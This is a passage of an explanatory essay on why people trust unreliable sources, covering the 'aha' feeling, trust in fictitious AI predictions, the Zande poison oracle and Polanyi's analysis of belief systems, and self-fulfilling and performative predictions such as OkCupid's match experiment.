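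This makes us easy to exploit, because someone can produce the feeling without the understanding. According to Nguyen, people who understand a subject can sort its parts into categories, see connections, come up with explanations and pass them on to others. A manipulator can offer a system that makes all of this feel easy. Unlike an honest investigator, the manipulator doesn't have to fit explanations to awkward facts and can choose whichever are most satisfying. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and the simple numerical targets of bureaucracies. The zodiac has a similar appeal, because someone who learns the twelve signs can quickly classify everyone she knows and explain most of their quarrels.

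Nguyen's argument is compatible with clarity being a good guide in general, and people who solve a puzzle with a sudden "aha" are usually right. But the feeling can mislead when it has some other cause. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues tested this in *The dark side of Eureka* (2020) by showing 300 people factual claims in which one word was an anagram, such as a scrambled "lithium" in a sentence about the lightest metal. People rated claims, including false ones, as truer if they had solved the anagram, especially if the solution had come with an "aha".

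Solving the anagram showed only that the person had found a word. But people who knew more might have found the anagrams easier, and who solved which was not random. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022), Laukkonen and colleagues therefore used claims that general knowledge can't easily settle, such as that people's core qualities are fixed. They found the same pattern in experiments with 3,000 people. In a further experiment with 1,564 people, the pattern appeared only when the claim and the "aha" came at the same moment. This is hard to explain if good solvers are just more inclined to agree with such claims.

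These experiments used small puzzles, and nobody has shown that a personality reading works the same way. But a reading offers many chances for a similar error. When a client remembers an episode that matches a vague sentence, the satisfaction of finding the match may make the sentence seem truer and lead her to credit the astrologer for a connection she made herself.

### Predictions from machines

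Guidance from AI can produce the same feeling. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Eunhae Lee and colleagues at MIT gave 238 people fictitious predictions about their behaviour as investors, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology. People who believed the astrological or personality-based predictions also tended to believe those attributed to AI. Belief in the AI predictions was higher among people who believed in the paranormal and among those who viewed AI favourably. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that more analytical thinkers believed these predictions less.

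This correlation doesn't show that superstition makes people trust AI, since some people may just give high ratings to whatever they are shown. The study also doesn't show whether real AI predictions are any good. But the predictions it used were fictitious, so participants who judged them valid and personal had no sound basis for doing so.

People who use a system repeatedly can notice its mistakes, but whether this helps them judge the system may depend on the task, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) found in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. They built simulated AI systems that were right 80% of the time in every round and asked people after each round how accurate the system was. In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether a system had correctly marked the human faces in photographs. They thought the system was less accurate in the third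 round than in the first.

In the second experiment, 144 people judged a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and displayed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. This time, people thought the system was more accurate after every round. A third experiment, with 94 participants, varied the order of the passage groups and found a similar rise in perceived accuracy from the first round to the last. Even people who gave the system no feedback thought it had improved.

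Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how clear the errors were. Anyone can see that a box around a tree is not a box around a face. But there is no single correct list of the five most important words, so people can gradually come to accept the system's way of choosing them. If so, people mistook familiarity with the system's reasoning for an improvement in its accuracy. The experiments don't establish this, because the tasks differed in other ways too. The text system gave reasons for its answers and the image system did not, so the reasons themselves may have persuaded people.

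The experiments also compared different kinds of feedback. People who redrew the boxes around faces thought the system had changed for the worse over the session, compared with people who only marked its answers right or wrong. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy. In the text experiments, the kind of feedback made no significant difference to any of these measures. Letting people correct the system therefore didn't reliably lead them to its true accuracy of 80%, perhaps because nobody showed them a running score.

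### When the feeling is the right standard

This standard may seem too strict when satisfaction is what a person wants from guidance. If a woman asks a chatbot for a poem to read at her father's funeral and the poem moves her, no experiment could show that it didn't. She is the best judge of that, just as she is of whether she enjoys a song or a recipe, or whether a letter consoles her. Likewise, if a man reads his horoscope at breakfast because it cheers him up, Carlson's test gives him no reason to stop.

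This defence works as long as he wants only cheer from the horoscope, but people often want more without quite realising it. One way to find out is to imagine learning that everyone had received the same text. The mourner loses nothing if thousands of other families have used her poem. But Forer's students had thought they were learning something about themselves, and they laughed when they found out they weren't.

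That question doesn't reveal every hidden claim. A medium might tell every widow that her husband forgives her, and one widow might not mind that the others heard the same thing. But she would probably mind if it were false, because her comfort comes from believing that her husband forgives her. Her comfort is real, and other people may have good reason not to disturb it, but it isn't evidence that the medium can speak to the dead.

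Everyday advice often mixes the two. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that her sister is cold to her because the sister envies her career. The explanation makes sense of a long quarrel, and she feels better. She knows the explanation was a relief, but that doesn't show that her sister is envious, and the chatbot has never met her sister. If she acts on the explanation by being less open about her work, she may find her sister colder still.

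Even claims about one's own tastes and feelings can go beyond what one feels at the moment. A listener who says "I like this song" doesn't need to check, but if she says "this app knows my taste," she means that its choices please her more than others would have, which she can't tell without hearing some of the others. Likewise, "talking to it helps me" may be true only in the sense that talking about anything pleasant helps. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, participants felt no better after discussing their problems with a chatbot than after discussing their hobbies. Someone who is relieved to hear that she should leave her husband can't yet know how she will feel in a year.

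A person can use even a random source sensibly. She may draw tarot cards as prompts for thinking about her life, knowing that the shuffle decides which cards come up. If a card showing a man carrying a heavy load makes her think she is overworked, she can check her diary or ask a friend. She may be right, and the card may have helped her see it. But she never believed that the cards contained information about her, so she has no reason to trust the next one more.

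## How an oracle survives wrong answers

A woman who knows that the shuffle chooses her tarot cards doesn't need to explain a card that doesn't fit her life. The Azande of central Africa believed that their poison oracle knew the answers, so they needed to explain its failures. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Azande between 1926 and 1930, wrote in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) that "The poison oracle does not err" was every Zande's credo, although they often saw the oracle contradict itself.

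### A consultation

Azande usually consulted the oracle after a misfortune, such as an illness or a failed hunt. Unless the cause was plain incompetence or a broken taboo, they suspected that a neighbour with a grudge had bewitched them. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes the oracle, *benge*, as a strychnine-type poison from the root of a creeper. People often consulted it at the edge of the fields, away from their homes, to keep the matter secret and avoid witchcraft.

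*Oracles* (Leeson, 2014) reconstructs the procedure from Evans-Pritchard's writings. An operator gave the poison to a fowl. The questioner spent five or ten minutes telling the poison about the case, as he would have told a chief's court, and asked it to kill the fowl if the neighbour was guilty and spare it if he was innocent. A second fowl then received the poison with the alternatives reversed, so its survival would confirm guilt. The verdict was valid only if one bird died and the other lived.

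After a guilty verdict, the questioner had the dead bird's wing delivered to the neighbour on a stick. Custom required the neighbour to blow water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill and to say that he was sorry and hadn't known. Azande believed that people could bewitch others without knowing it, so he couldn't rule out his own guilt. His apology would have seemed to confirm the verdict, but he would have made it whether the verdict was right or wrong.

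### What the second test does

For some sources, reversing the question would be a good safeguard. Suppose each bird independently gives the right answer with probability *a*, whichever way the question is put. The two answers are both right with probability *a*² and both wrong with probability (1 − *a*)², so a consistent verdict is right with probability *a*² / (*a*² + (1 − *a*)²). If single answers are right 90% of the time, consistent verdicts are right about 99% of the time. The figure falls to 69% if single answers are right 60% of the time, and to 50% if they are right only half the time.

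Evans-Pritchard recorded what happened to 49 fowls, of which 22 died and 27 lived. The table shows the possible results if each bird has a 50% chance of dying, whatever the question, and how they change if a stronger poison raises that chance to 80%.

| First fowl | Second fowl | Verdict | Poison kills 50% | Poison kills 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | Lives | Guilty | 25% | 16% |
| Lives | Dies | Innocent | 25% | 16% |
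| Dies | Dies | None | 25% | 64% |
| Lives | Lives | None | 25% | 4% |

With the weaker poison, half of all consultations produce a valid verdict. The second test removes contradictory results, but half of the valid verdicts are still wrong. A man who obtained valid verdicts on five neighbours would have a 97% chance of being told that at least one of them was a witch.

The double test divides verdicts equally between guilty and innocent whatever the strength of the poison, provided the two birds are equally likely to die. Leeson argues that the test keeps verdicts balanced by ruling out poison that is too strong or too weak, but strong poison spoils more consultations without changing how the remaining verdicts are divided. Tossing a bent coin twice and ignoring two heads or two tails gives a fair result for the same reason.

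Azande also tested each new batch of poison. If it killed every bird, they called it "foolish". If about four medium-sized birds in a row survived, they stopped testing and later threw the batch away. This was a real test because a batch could fail it, but it checked only whether the poison killed some birds and spared others, which a poison that killed at random would also do.

They could have learned more from the contradictions. An oracle whose single answers were right 90% of the time would contradict itself in 18% of consultations, while a random one would do so in 50%. A contradiction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.18/0.50, or 0.36, and a consistent verdict has one of 0.82/0.50, or 1.64. If five out of ten consultations are consistent, a person who starts at even odds and counts all ten should end up about 7% confident that the oracle is 90% accurate rather than random. Someone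 who discards the five contradictions as spoiled tests will end up 92% confident.

### Explaining a failure

Azande had many reasons to discard an oracle's wrong answers. Evans-Pritchard listed eight explanations for an oracle that answered yes and then no to the same question, and called such explanations *secondary elaborations*. Polanyi (1952) repeats several of them in *The Stability Of Beliefs*. Someone might have gathered the wrong variety of creeper or broken a taboo. Witchcraft might have corrupted the poison, or the owners of the forest where the creeper grew might have spoiled it in anger. Since the questioner was supposed to give the oracle every detail of the case, others could also blame him for putting the question badly.

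Most of these explanations assume the beliefs that the failure might have called into question. Before a consultation the operator had to abstain from sex and from certain meats, but breaking this rule could make an answer false only if the poison could otherwise give true answers. Witchcraft could corrupt the poison only if there were witches, and people relied on the oracle to identify witches. Even the "wrong poison" explanation was hard to separate from these beliefs. Evans-Pritchard asked what would happen if someone gave a fowl the poison without first addressing the poison. Azande replied that if the bird died, its death would prove the poison wasn't good *benge*.

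It is often reasonable to explain a failure this way. A chemist who gets contradictory results will also suspect a contaminated sample, but can test the sample separately and may find it clean. The explanation should also make people less confident in results they like. If an unnoticed breach of taboo can make the birds die at random, half of the spoiled consultations will still look valid, and nobody can tell them from the sound ones. Defenders of facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand at a keyboard, also explained failed tests but kept trusting the successes.

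Someone dissatisfied with a verdict could appeal, ultimately to the king's oracle. *Spiders In and Out of Court* points out that this oracle used the same poison and the same technique as the lower ones. It could disagree with a lower oracle, so appealing was not pointless, but it could not show that *benge* was reliable, just as looking again cannot show that eyesight is reliable. This problem is called epistemic circularity.

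Evans-Pritchard also asked what would happen if someone gave more poison to a bird that had survived the usual dose. Azande thought that only a European would waste good poison on such an experiment. They also had a practical reason to save the poison, because the creeper it came from grew in the Belgian Congo and the British authorities imposed stiff penalties for crossing the border to get it.

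The experiment may have seemed pointless for a deeper reason. Hanson argues in *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* that experiments make sense only to people who think hidden causes work with mechanical regularity. The Dinka, another people of southern Sudan, could explain a failed sacrifice by saying that Divinity had refused to respond. If a power can refuse, one failure is weak evidence against its existence. But a success is also weaker evidence for it, because the more often the power refuses, the less its record differs from what chance would produce.

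### Polanyi's three features

Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, thought the Zande case showed how belief systems in general resist evidence. The first of the three features he identified is *circularity*. People defend each belief by relying on the others, so they can answer objections one at a time without doubting the whole. Dennis and Rooke's *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion* quotes Evans-Pritchard's description of Zande vengeance, which worked like this. When a man's death was blamed on witchcraft, his family made magic to avenge him. Sooner or later someone else in the neighbourhood died, and the oracles declared that the magic had killed him. The second man's family then made magic in turn. The magic almost always seemed to work, since neighbours die eventually, and its apparent success gave people no reason to doubt the oracles that had confirmed it.

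People can also confirm one another's mistakes. Polanyi retells a story from a traveller in southern Africa about two men who went looking for honey. One found four trees full of it, the other only one. When a lion killed the luckier man, a soothsayer's oracle declared that his envious companion had turned into the lion. The companion denied it, failed a poison ordeal and confessed. Polanyi thinks the companion came to believe the charge because he and his accusers shared a framework that had no place for accidents. But they had also tortured him, so his confession is poor evidence of what he believed.

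The second feature is a *reserve of further explanations*, such as the eight available when an oracle contradicts itself. Polanyi compares them to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers added to planetary orbits to make a theory fit what they saw.

Polanyi calls the third feature *suppressed nucleation*. A new theory needs many supporting facts, but people encounter them one at a time and dismiss each as trivial because they don't yet have the theory, so the facts never accumulate. If a fowl died without anyone addressing the poison, a Zande would have dismissed it as one bad batch instead of counting it as the first sign of a natural poison.

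This last feature helps to explain why people neglect half of the likelihood ratio, which is how often the birds would give consistent answers if the oracle knew nothing. To consider that, a person must be able to imagine that the oracle knows nothing and that the birds die for some other reason. The anthropologist Robin Horton thought that people in traditional African societies saw a frightening chaos as the only alternative to the received theory. Hanson objects that this assumes everyone would naturally test their general beliefs if they felt safe enough.

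Polanyi claims that science also has all three features. Svante Arrhenius proposed that when a substance such as salt or acetic acid dissolves in water, some of it splits into charged particles, in equilibrium with the rest. His theory fitted the measurements for weak acids such as acetic acid, but not those for common salt or sulphuric acid. For more than 30 years, chemists listed the discrepancies in textbooks as "anomalies" and kept believing the theory, giving it up only when someone had worked out a better one.

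Polanyi's other example is H. B. Baker, who from the 1890s reported that extreme drying could stop chemical reactions that are normally very fast. The drying sometimes took up to three years, so when other chemists failed to repeat his results, people could suppose that their samples weren't dry enough. Chemists eventually lost interest in Baker's findings without disproving them, because the findings no longer fitted what chemists believed about reactions. Polanyi compares this to the Azande dismissing Evans-Pritchard's experiments. He thinks scientists are more often right about which facts to ignore, but also that nobody can fully justify preferring science to magic without declaring a personal belief in science.

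The example of Arrhenius's theory is less damaging than it looks. The chemists published the results that didn't fit, so anyone with a rival theory could use them, and the rival theory had to explain them. By contrast, a Zande questioner who got a contradictory result was supposed to ask again, and the person who counted the birds was a foreign visitor. Baker's case supports Polanyi better, since the decision to ignore those results rested on a theory, not on new tests. Both cases show that surviving objections is weak evidence that a belief system is true, since false ones can survive them too.

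### When an objection becomes support

Someone who explains a failure away doesn't count it as evidence. In some belief systems, people go further and count it as a success. Polanyi mentions Stypulkovsky, a leader of the Polish underground whom the Soviet authorities accused along with eleven others. The others confessed, but he refused. The prosecution took his refusal as a sign that the other confessions were genuine, since it showed that a prisoner could refuse.

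In his thesis *Here be Dragons*, Boudry (2011) finds the same pattern in Freud's psychoanalysis. Freud held that every dream fulfils a wish. One patient then dreamt of spending her holidays with the mother-in-law she despised. Freud concluded that the dream fulfilled her wish for him to be wrong. He also took a patient's resistance to an interpretation as a sign that it was correct, and explained critics' objections as resistance too.

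If a patient's denial makes an interpretation more probable, her agreement must make it less probable, by the same averaging rule that applied to the fuel gauge. But Freud didn't treat agreement as a refutation either. When patients' dreams fitted the theory suspiciously well, he could say the patients were complying with the analyst. Whether a patient resisted or complied depended on the strength of mental forces that Freud admitted nobody could measure in advance.

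Psychoanalysts can reason like this honestly. Boudry argues that the reasoning follows from the theory itself, which describes the unconscious as a part of the mind that actively hides from discovery. If that were true, analysts should expect resistance. Boudry therefore distinguishes defences built into a theory from excuses that its supporters add later. Other critics of Freud, such as Adolf Grünbaum, disagree and blame individual analysts for the evasions. Either way, a patient who doubted an interpretation could not use her doubts as evidence against it.

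Self-confirming loops also occur in psychoanalysis. The psychoanalyst Judd Marmor observed in 1962 that the patients of each school produced just the data that supported their analyst's theory. The followers of Freud, Adler and Jung could all point to confirming cases, although their theories conflicted. Since each theory would produce such cases when its own analysts applied it, the cases can't show which theory is right.

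### How firm the faith was

This account of the Azande depends heavily on one observer, Evans-Pritchard. Lombard, Braak and Hillary (2024), in *Revisiting the Azande*, report that critics have often said he overemphasized order and ignored the colonial setting. They partly defend him, noting that his later work showed he was aware of both problems, but add that his book uses the present tense for a reconstruction of Zande life some decades earlier. *Witchcraft and selfcraft* cites a similar complaint by Eva Gillies, who edited the abridged edition, that the book made Zande society look misleadingly stable.

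Geschiere's *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later* contrasts the original book's orderly system with the uncertainty and disorder that anthropologists have found in more recent studies of witchcraft. These studies give reason to suspect that a tidy list of eight explanations makes Azande reactions to a failed consultation look more uniform than they were, though the studies don't show what Azande privately thought in the 1920s.

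Evans-Pritchard also reported that Azande trusted witch-doctors less than the poison oracle, and that they readily called a particular witch-doctor a fraud without concluding that all witch-doctors were frauds. Doubting one practitioner can even protect a practice, because people can blame failures on that practitioner instead of the practice.

The beliefs have also changed. Braak (2024), in *Witchcraft, disputes, and trials among the Azande (2014–2016)*, reports that *mangu*, the kind of witchcraft at the centre of Evans-Pritchard's book, has disappeared among the Azande of South Sudan, while other kinds of magic keep arising. Polanyi's three features can explain how people keep a belief when answers go wrong, but they don't make the belief permanent.

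### Whether the oracle was supposed to be accurate

The philosopher Peter Winch argued in 1964 that the oracle should not be judged as a failed scientific instrument. Evans-Pritchard had held that Zande ideas about witchcraft conflicted with objective reality, as science reveals it. Winch replied that this comparison required a concept of reality that made sense outside science, and that Evans-Pritchard had used the scientific one. According to *Synopsis of Winch*, Winch denied that Zande notions of witchcraft formed a theory for gaining "a quasi-scientific understanding of the world". This would explain why Azande did not resolve contradictions that a scientist would feel obliged to settle.

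Winch also considered how people come to terms with depending on things they can't control, such as a harvest that may fail whatever they do. *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006) quotes his suggestion that Zande magical rites, like Christian prayers, may "express an attitude to contingencies, rather than an attempt to control these". A rite that expresses an attitude makes no prediction, so it does not fail when the crop does.

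Critics worried that such arguments put a practice beyond criticism. *Understanding a Primitive Society*, a reply to Winch's article of the same name, discusses a similar defence of religion as a "language game" with its own standards of reason. Some people saw this defence as a subtle way for believers to evade criticism. Dennis and Rooke side with Winch and argue that comparing Zande beliefs with science only gets in the way of understanding Zande life.

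One can understand a practice without deciding whether its claims are true, but the Azande themselves seem to have cared about accuracy. They asked the oracle whether a particular man was bewitching them, and acted on the answer. Evans-Pritchard wrote that they saw "as well as we" that a false prophecy needed an explanation. It would not have needed one if nobody had expected true answers. Winch's reading fits the rites that followed a misfortune better than it fits the question of who had caused it.

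### How a random oracle could be useful

Leeson accepts that the Azande believed the oracle was accurate, and argues that it served them well without being accurate. Neighbours in a small community constantly offend each other in ways no court can settle. Suppose two of them have quarrelled and each must decide whether to apologise. If only one apologises, he scores 0 and the other, whose pride is intact, scores 2. If both apologise, each scores 1. If neither does, the quarrel gets worse and each scores −1.

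Without anything to coordinate them, the only equilibrium in which both men behave alike is for each to refuse to apologise half the time. Neither apologises in a quarter of their quarrels, and each man averages 0.5. Suppose they consult an oracle that picks one of them at random as the wrongdoer, tells him to apologise, and tells the other to refuse. If a man expects his neighbour to obey, he does best to obey too. When the oracle tells him to apologise, he gets 0 for obeying and −1 for refusing. When it tells him to refuse, he gets 2 for obeying and 1 for apologising. If both obey, one of them apologises in every quarrel, and their average score doubles to 1. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*, because both players follow the same public signal.

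In this model the oracle works because it is random. If it always favoured the same man, the other would stop obeying it, but the double test guarantees that it favours each of them equally often. The oracle doesn't need to be accurate, and an openly tossed coin would work as well, provided each man expected the other to obey it. Faith in the oracle gave the Azande that expectation, and perhaps also made it easier for the loser to apologise sincerely.

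Real consultations were less even-handed than the model. After a guilty verdict, the accused had to apologise formally, but after an innocent one, the questioner only had to become friendly again. Women could rarely consult the oracle except through a man, and poor men usually needed a richer relative or patron. Evans-Pritchard's 1935 article *Witchcraft* reports that nobles, and to a lesser degree rich and powerful commoners, were immune from accusation, and that known witches tended to be people the community already disliked. Lombard and colleagues quote the anthropologist Thomas Beidelman's view that witchcraft helped some Azande to dominate others. Leeson concedes some of these inequalities and the lack of data on how often people consulted the oracle.

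Leeson also argues that long-lasting superstitions must be useful, because rational people would otherwise have dropped them. But if Polanyi is right, a belief can last because its holders have an answer to every objection, whether or not it does them any good. The oracle's survival is therefore weak evidence that it was useful. Better evidence is that, after a verdict, an accused man apologised and two neighbours could speak to each other again.

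Evans-Pritchard was sure that witches could not exist, but he kept a supply of the poison and ran his household by the oracle's decisions. He called this "as satisfactory a way of running my home and affairs as any other". If an unreliable oracle could satisfy a man who didn't believe in it, a believer's satisfaction is very weak evidence of its accuracy. A Zande who saw a quarrel end after a verdict had good reason to value the oracle. But he would also have taken the peace as a sign that the oracle had found the guilty man, even though a verdict against an innocent man would have ended the quarrel just as well.

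South Sudanese Azande stopped using their poison oracle around the 1990s because war in the Congo made it impossible to fetch the poison, not because the oracle had given wrong answers. Markó reports in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* that they still speak of *benge* with sorrow and have adopted a neighbouring people's oracle in its place. The new oracle's operator cuts a chicken's throat and reads the verdict from where the bird dies and how its body lies.

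## Predictions that bring about their own outcome

The Azande needed excuses for their oracle because its answers sometimes contradicted each other. When a source influences the events it predicts, its believers have fewer failures to explain. The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth discussed this in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), a paper on why people stay confident in judgements that have little validity. For example, a waiter who is too busy to serve every table well might look after the customers he expects to tip generously and neglect the others. The neglected customers leave small tips, and he concludes that he is good at reading people.

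Suppose a waiter uses customers' shoes to predict who will tip generously, and gives those customers better service. Shoes are unrelated to tipping, but good service earns a generous tip 80% of the time and poor service 30% of the time. He will be right about 80% of the customers he favours and 70% of those he neglects, or 75% overall if he divides them evenly. If he served everyone equally well, he would be right half the time. Each evening brings more results of the same kind, so he will become more confident without getting any better at spotting generous customers.

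He could find out by reversing his service on some evenings, giving good service to customers he expects to tip little and poor service to those he expects to tip well. If shoes don't predict tips, he will be right about only 25% of customers on those evenings, and his average across normal and reversed evenings will be 50%. If he can judge generosity from shoes, the average will be higher. But the better his judgement, the more tips this experiment will cost him, so he has a reason never to try it.

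Hogarth later gave another example in *Educating Intuition* (2001), taken from the memoirs of the physician Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a doctor in a New York hospital was famous for recognising typhoid before its symptoms were clear. He felt patients' tongues, going from bed to bed without washing his hands. A week or two later, many of the patients he had picked out came down with typhoid, which he had probably given them. Unlike the rumour in Merton's story of the bank, the doctor's predictions could come true without anyone believing them, because the examination itself spread the disease.

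### Testing a match percentage

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid described an experiment much like the one the waiter avoids. The site shows any two users a "match percentage", which it calculates from their answers to a list of questions. Users also say which answers they want from a partner and how much each question matters, from 0 points for "irrelevant" to 250 for "mandatory" (Malysz, 2016, *OKCupid*). The site works out what share of each person's points the other has earned, then takes the geometric mean of the two shares. If a man's answers earn 90% of a woman's points and hers earn 40% of his, their match is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 60%. The site lowers this figure if they have answered few questions in common.

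By the company's own measures, the percentage worked well, since pairs with high percentages had longer conversations and more often exchanged contact details. But the site's co-founder, Rudder (2014), wrote in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that "maybe it works just because we tell people it does". To test this, the company told pairs with a calculated match of 30% that their match was 90%. It later told good matches that they were bad ones. According to the sociologist Wade (2014), the full experiment used pairs with calculated matches of 30%, 60% and 90% and showed each pair one of these figures at random, so the displayed figure was wrong two thirds of the time.

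The company counted an exchange of four messages as a conversation. The table shows the chance that a first message led to a conversation for each of the four extreme combinations. The figures come from CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'*.

| Calculated match | Shown as 30% | Shown as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Normally the site showed everyone the figure it had calculated, so the company could compare only the 10% with the 20%. That difference combines the effect of being a good match with the effect of being told so, but the company could easily have credited all of it to the formula. The experiment separated the two effects. Telling people they were a good match added 7 percentage points for bad matches and 4 for good ones. Being a good match added 6 points when both people saw 30%, and 3 points when both saw 90%. The displayed number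 therefore accounts for between 4 and 7 points of the 10-point difference, depending on which effect one counts first, and real compatibility accounts for the rest.

A conversation is weaker evidence that two users are compatible when the site has shown them a high number than when it has shown them a low one. If a pair saw 90% before they started talking, the likelihood ratio in favour of their being a good match rather than a bad one is 20/17, or about 1.2. If they saw 30%, it is 16/10, or 1.6. Yet a good conversation after seeing a high number is the sort of experience that makes users trust the site.

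Rudder drew a stronger conclusion, that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth". This rests on comparing the 17% for bad matches shown as good with the 16% for good matches shown as bad. Refinery29 (2014) went further, telling readers that a bad match they think is good is even more likely to lead to a conversation. The figures can't support this without sample sizes, which the company did not publish. In *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014), Rudder said only that the experiment involved a "small number of users". For a gap between 16% and 17% to exceed twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, each group would need about 11,000 first messages. The gap between 17% and 20% would need about 1,300 per group, and the gap between 10% and 17% only about 200. That last gap, the effect of the false label on bad matches, is therefore the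 result least likely to be luck.

The percentages also leave out pairs in which nobody wrote a first message, and the false label affected who wrote. Malysz gives the chance of a first message between bad matches as 14.2% when the site displayed a 30% match and 16.9% when it displayed a 90% match. The extra people who wrote may have been more talkative or more easily impressed, which would make the two groups of conversations hard to compare. Multiplying the chance of a first message by the chance that it led to a conversation avoids this problem, because the result counts everyone who saw a number. By this measure, the false label roughly doubled the number of conversations between bad matches, from about 14 to 29 per 1,000 opportunities to write.

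An exchange of four messages doesn't show that two people went on a date, let alone began a relationship. The company saw a similar but noisier pattern in exchanges of contact details, and published nothing about what happened afterwards. The label may have worked partly because the percentage was usually informative. Someone who has got on better with 90% matches in the past has reason to give the next one a chance, even if the conversation starts badly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a site displaying random numbers could keep its users' trust for years.

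Press accounts of the experiment disagree. Mangalindan (2014), in *OKCupid*, reported that the false percentages led to more interaction but did not change how likely users were to hit it off. The company wrote in its post that, as far as it could measure, they did change this. The odds rose from 10% to 17%, an increase of 70%, but HuffPost's *What You Should Learn From OkCupid's Experiment* (2014) described the increase as more than 17%.

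Many users were angry that the site had lied to them, though it later told those who had sent messages their correct percentages. Rudder replied in the interview that without a test the company might have been misleading all of its four million monthly visitors. He said the formula had "kind of worked". The formula in this loop had some real validity, and the company could find out how much only by showing users false numbers.

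### Songs with inverted charts

False information may lose its effect if people have longer to discover the truth. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested this with an online music market in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). More than 12,000 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik and Watts then reversed the popularity ranking for some groups, so that the least popular song appeared to have the most downloads.

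For most songs, the false popularity became real, because later participants favoured songs that seemed popular. But the very best songs gradually recovered, so the overall ranking did not stay inverted. Participants in the inverted markets also downloaded fewer songs, presumably because they followed the chart to songs they didn't like.

A mediocre band that watched only its own song could have kept seeing evidence that the inverted chart was right. The evidence against the chart was that the best songs recovered and that the market had fewer downloads than one with a true chart. Noticing the shortfall required comparing the two markets. OkCupid's experiment also needed a comparison, but it followed each pair for only a few messages. If bad matches eventually tire of each other, the effect of a false label would fade, as the worst effects of the inverted chart did. The published figures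 don't show whether this happens.

### When a forecast confirms itself

The waiter and the dating site both changed how often their predictions came true. To describe this generally, let *p* be the published probability of an event and *f*(*p*) the probability that it happens once people have reacted to the forecast. The forecast confirms itself if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a *fixed point* of *f*.

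Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will fail. Depositors stay calm if the figure is below 50%, and the bank then has a 5% chance of failing. If the figure is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 95%. Suppose also that two countries have 100 such banks each. In one, the newspapers forecast a 5% chance for every bank, and about five fail. In the other, they forecast 95%, and about 95 fail. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly *calibrated*, which means that events given a certain probability happen that proportion of the time. Neither country's newspapers can find any error in their records, although the second set of forecasts led to about 90 more failures.

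Checking forecasts against results won't make the two countries' forecasts converge. A newspaper that starts by forecasting that 30% of banks will fail will see 5% fail and lower its forecast to 5%. One that starts at 70% will see 95% fail and raise its forecast to 95%. Both will have learned only how depositors respond to their forecasts, though they will think they have learned how safe banks are.

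A forecast can be a fixed point without influencing the outcome. For example, "The sun will rise tomorrow" is accurate because the sun rises whatever anyone predicts. Telling influence from foresight requires asking what would have happened after a different forecast, which is also Biggs's test for a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a newspaper always publishes 95%, it has no data on what happens after other forecasts.

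Some forecasts are instead self-defeating. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of traffic predictions. If an app recommends a clear route, drivers may jam it. In the extreme case, an event is certain to happen if its forecast is below 50% and certain not to happen otherwise. No forecast is then accurate, and a forecaster who keeps copying the latest result will alternate between 0% and 100% forever. Self-defeating forecasts at least produce visible errors, which give people a reason to distrust them.

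If small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome, at least one fixed point must exist, by a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. There may also be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI model forecasts bank runs, with

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

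The last term is zero when *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so any of these forecasts would be accurate. If the newspaper publishes 50%, the real chance of a run becomes 47.6%, and repeatedly revising the forecast to match the results takes it down to 10%. If the newspaper starts at 70%, the real chance is 71.8%, and the same procedure takes the forecast up to 90%. The 60% forecast is harder to reach because the procedure makes even the slightest error in either direction grow.

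### Retraining on the results

Developers of predictive models often follow the same procedure as the newspaper. They release a model, collect new data, retrain the model on that data and release it again. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyse what happens when the model has influenced the new data. They call a prediction *performative* if making it affects the outcome it predicts.

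A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best predictor of the data that result from its own use. Retraining it on those data gives the same model back. A model is *performatively optimal* if its errors on the data that result from its use are smaller than any other model's errors would be on the data that result from that other model's use. In general, the stable and optimal models are different.

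Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins whose bias also responds to the model's forecast. Suppose red coins naturally land heads 70% of the time, but the chance of heads rises 2 points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50%, and falls at the same rate below it. A forecast of 70% then raises the chance of heads to 74%. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and with further retraining both settle at 75%. That forecast is stable and accurate, though the coins' natural rate is still 70%.

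But the forecast that minimizes average squared error is 83.3%. Red coins would then land heads 76.7% of the time, so the forecast would be wrong by almost 7 points. Its expected squared error would still be lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188 for the accurate forecast, because the exaggeration makes the coins more predictable. The same holds in reverse for blue coins, which naturally land heads 30% of the time. Retraining alone will not lead developers to the exaggerated forecasts, and if they start with them, retraining will bring the forecast for red coins back to 75%.

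In this case retraining seems preferable, since it at least leads to accurate forecasts. Minimizing error is a poor goal if a model can reduce its errors by making people more predictable. But a stable model may also be far from what its users would choose. The newspapers' forecast of 95% for every bank was stable, and the depositors would have been much better off with the forecast of 5%.

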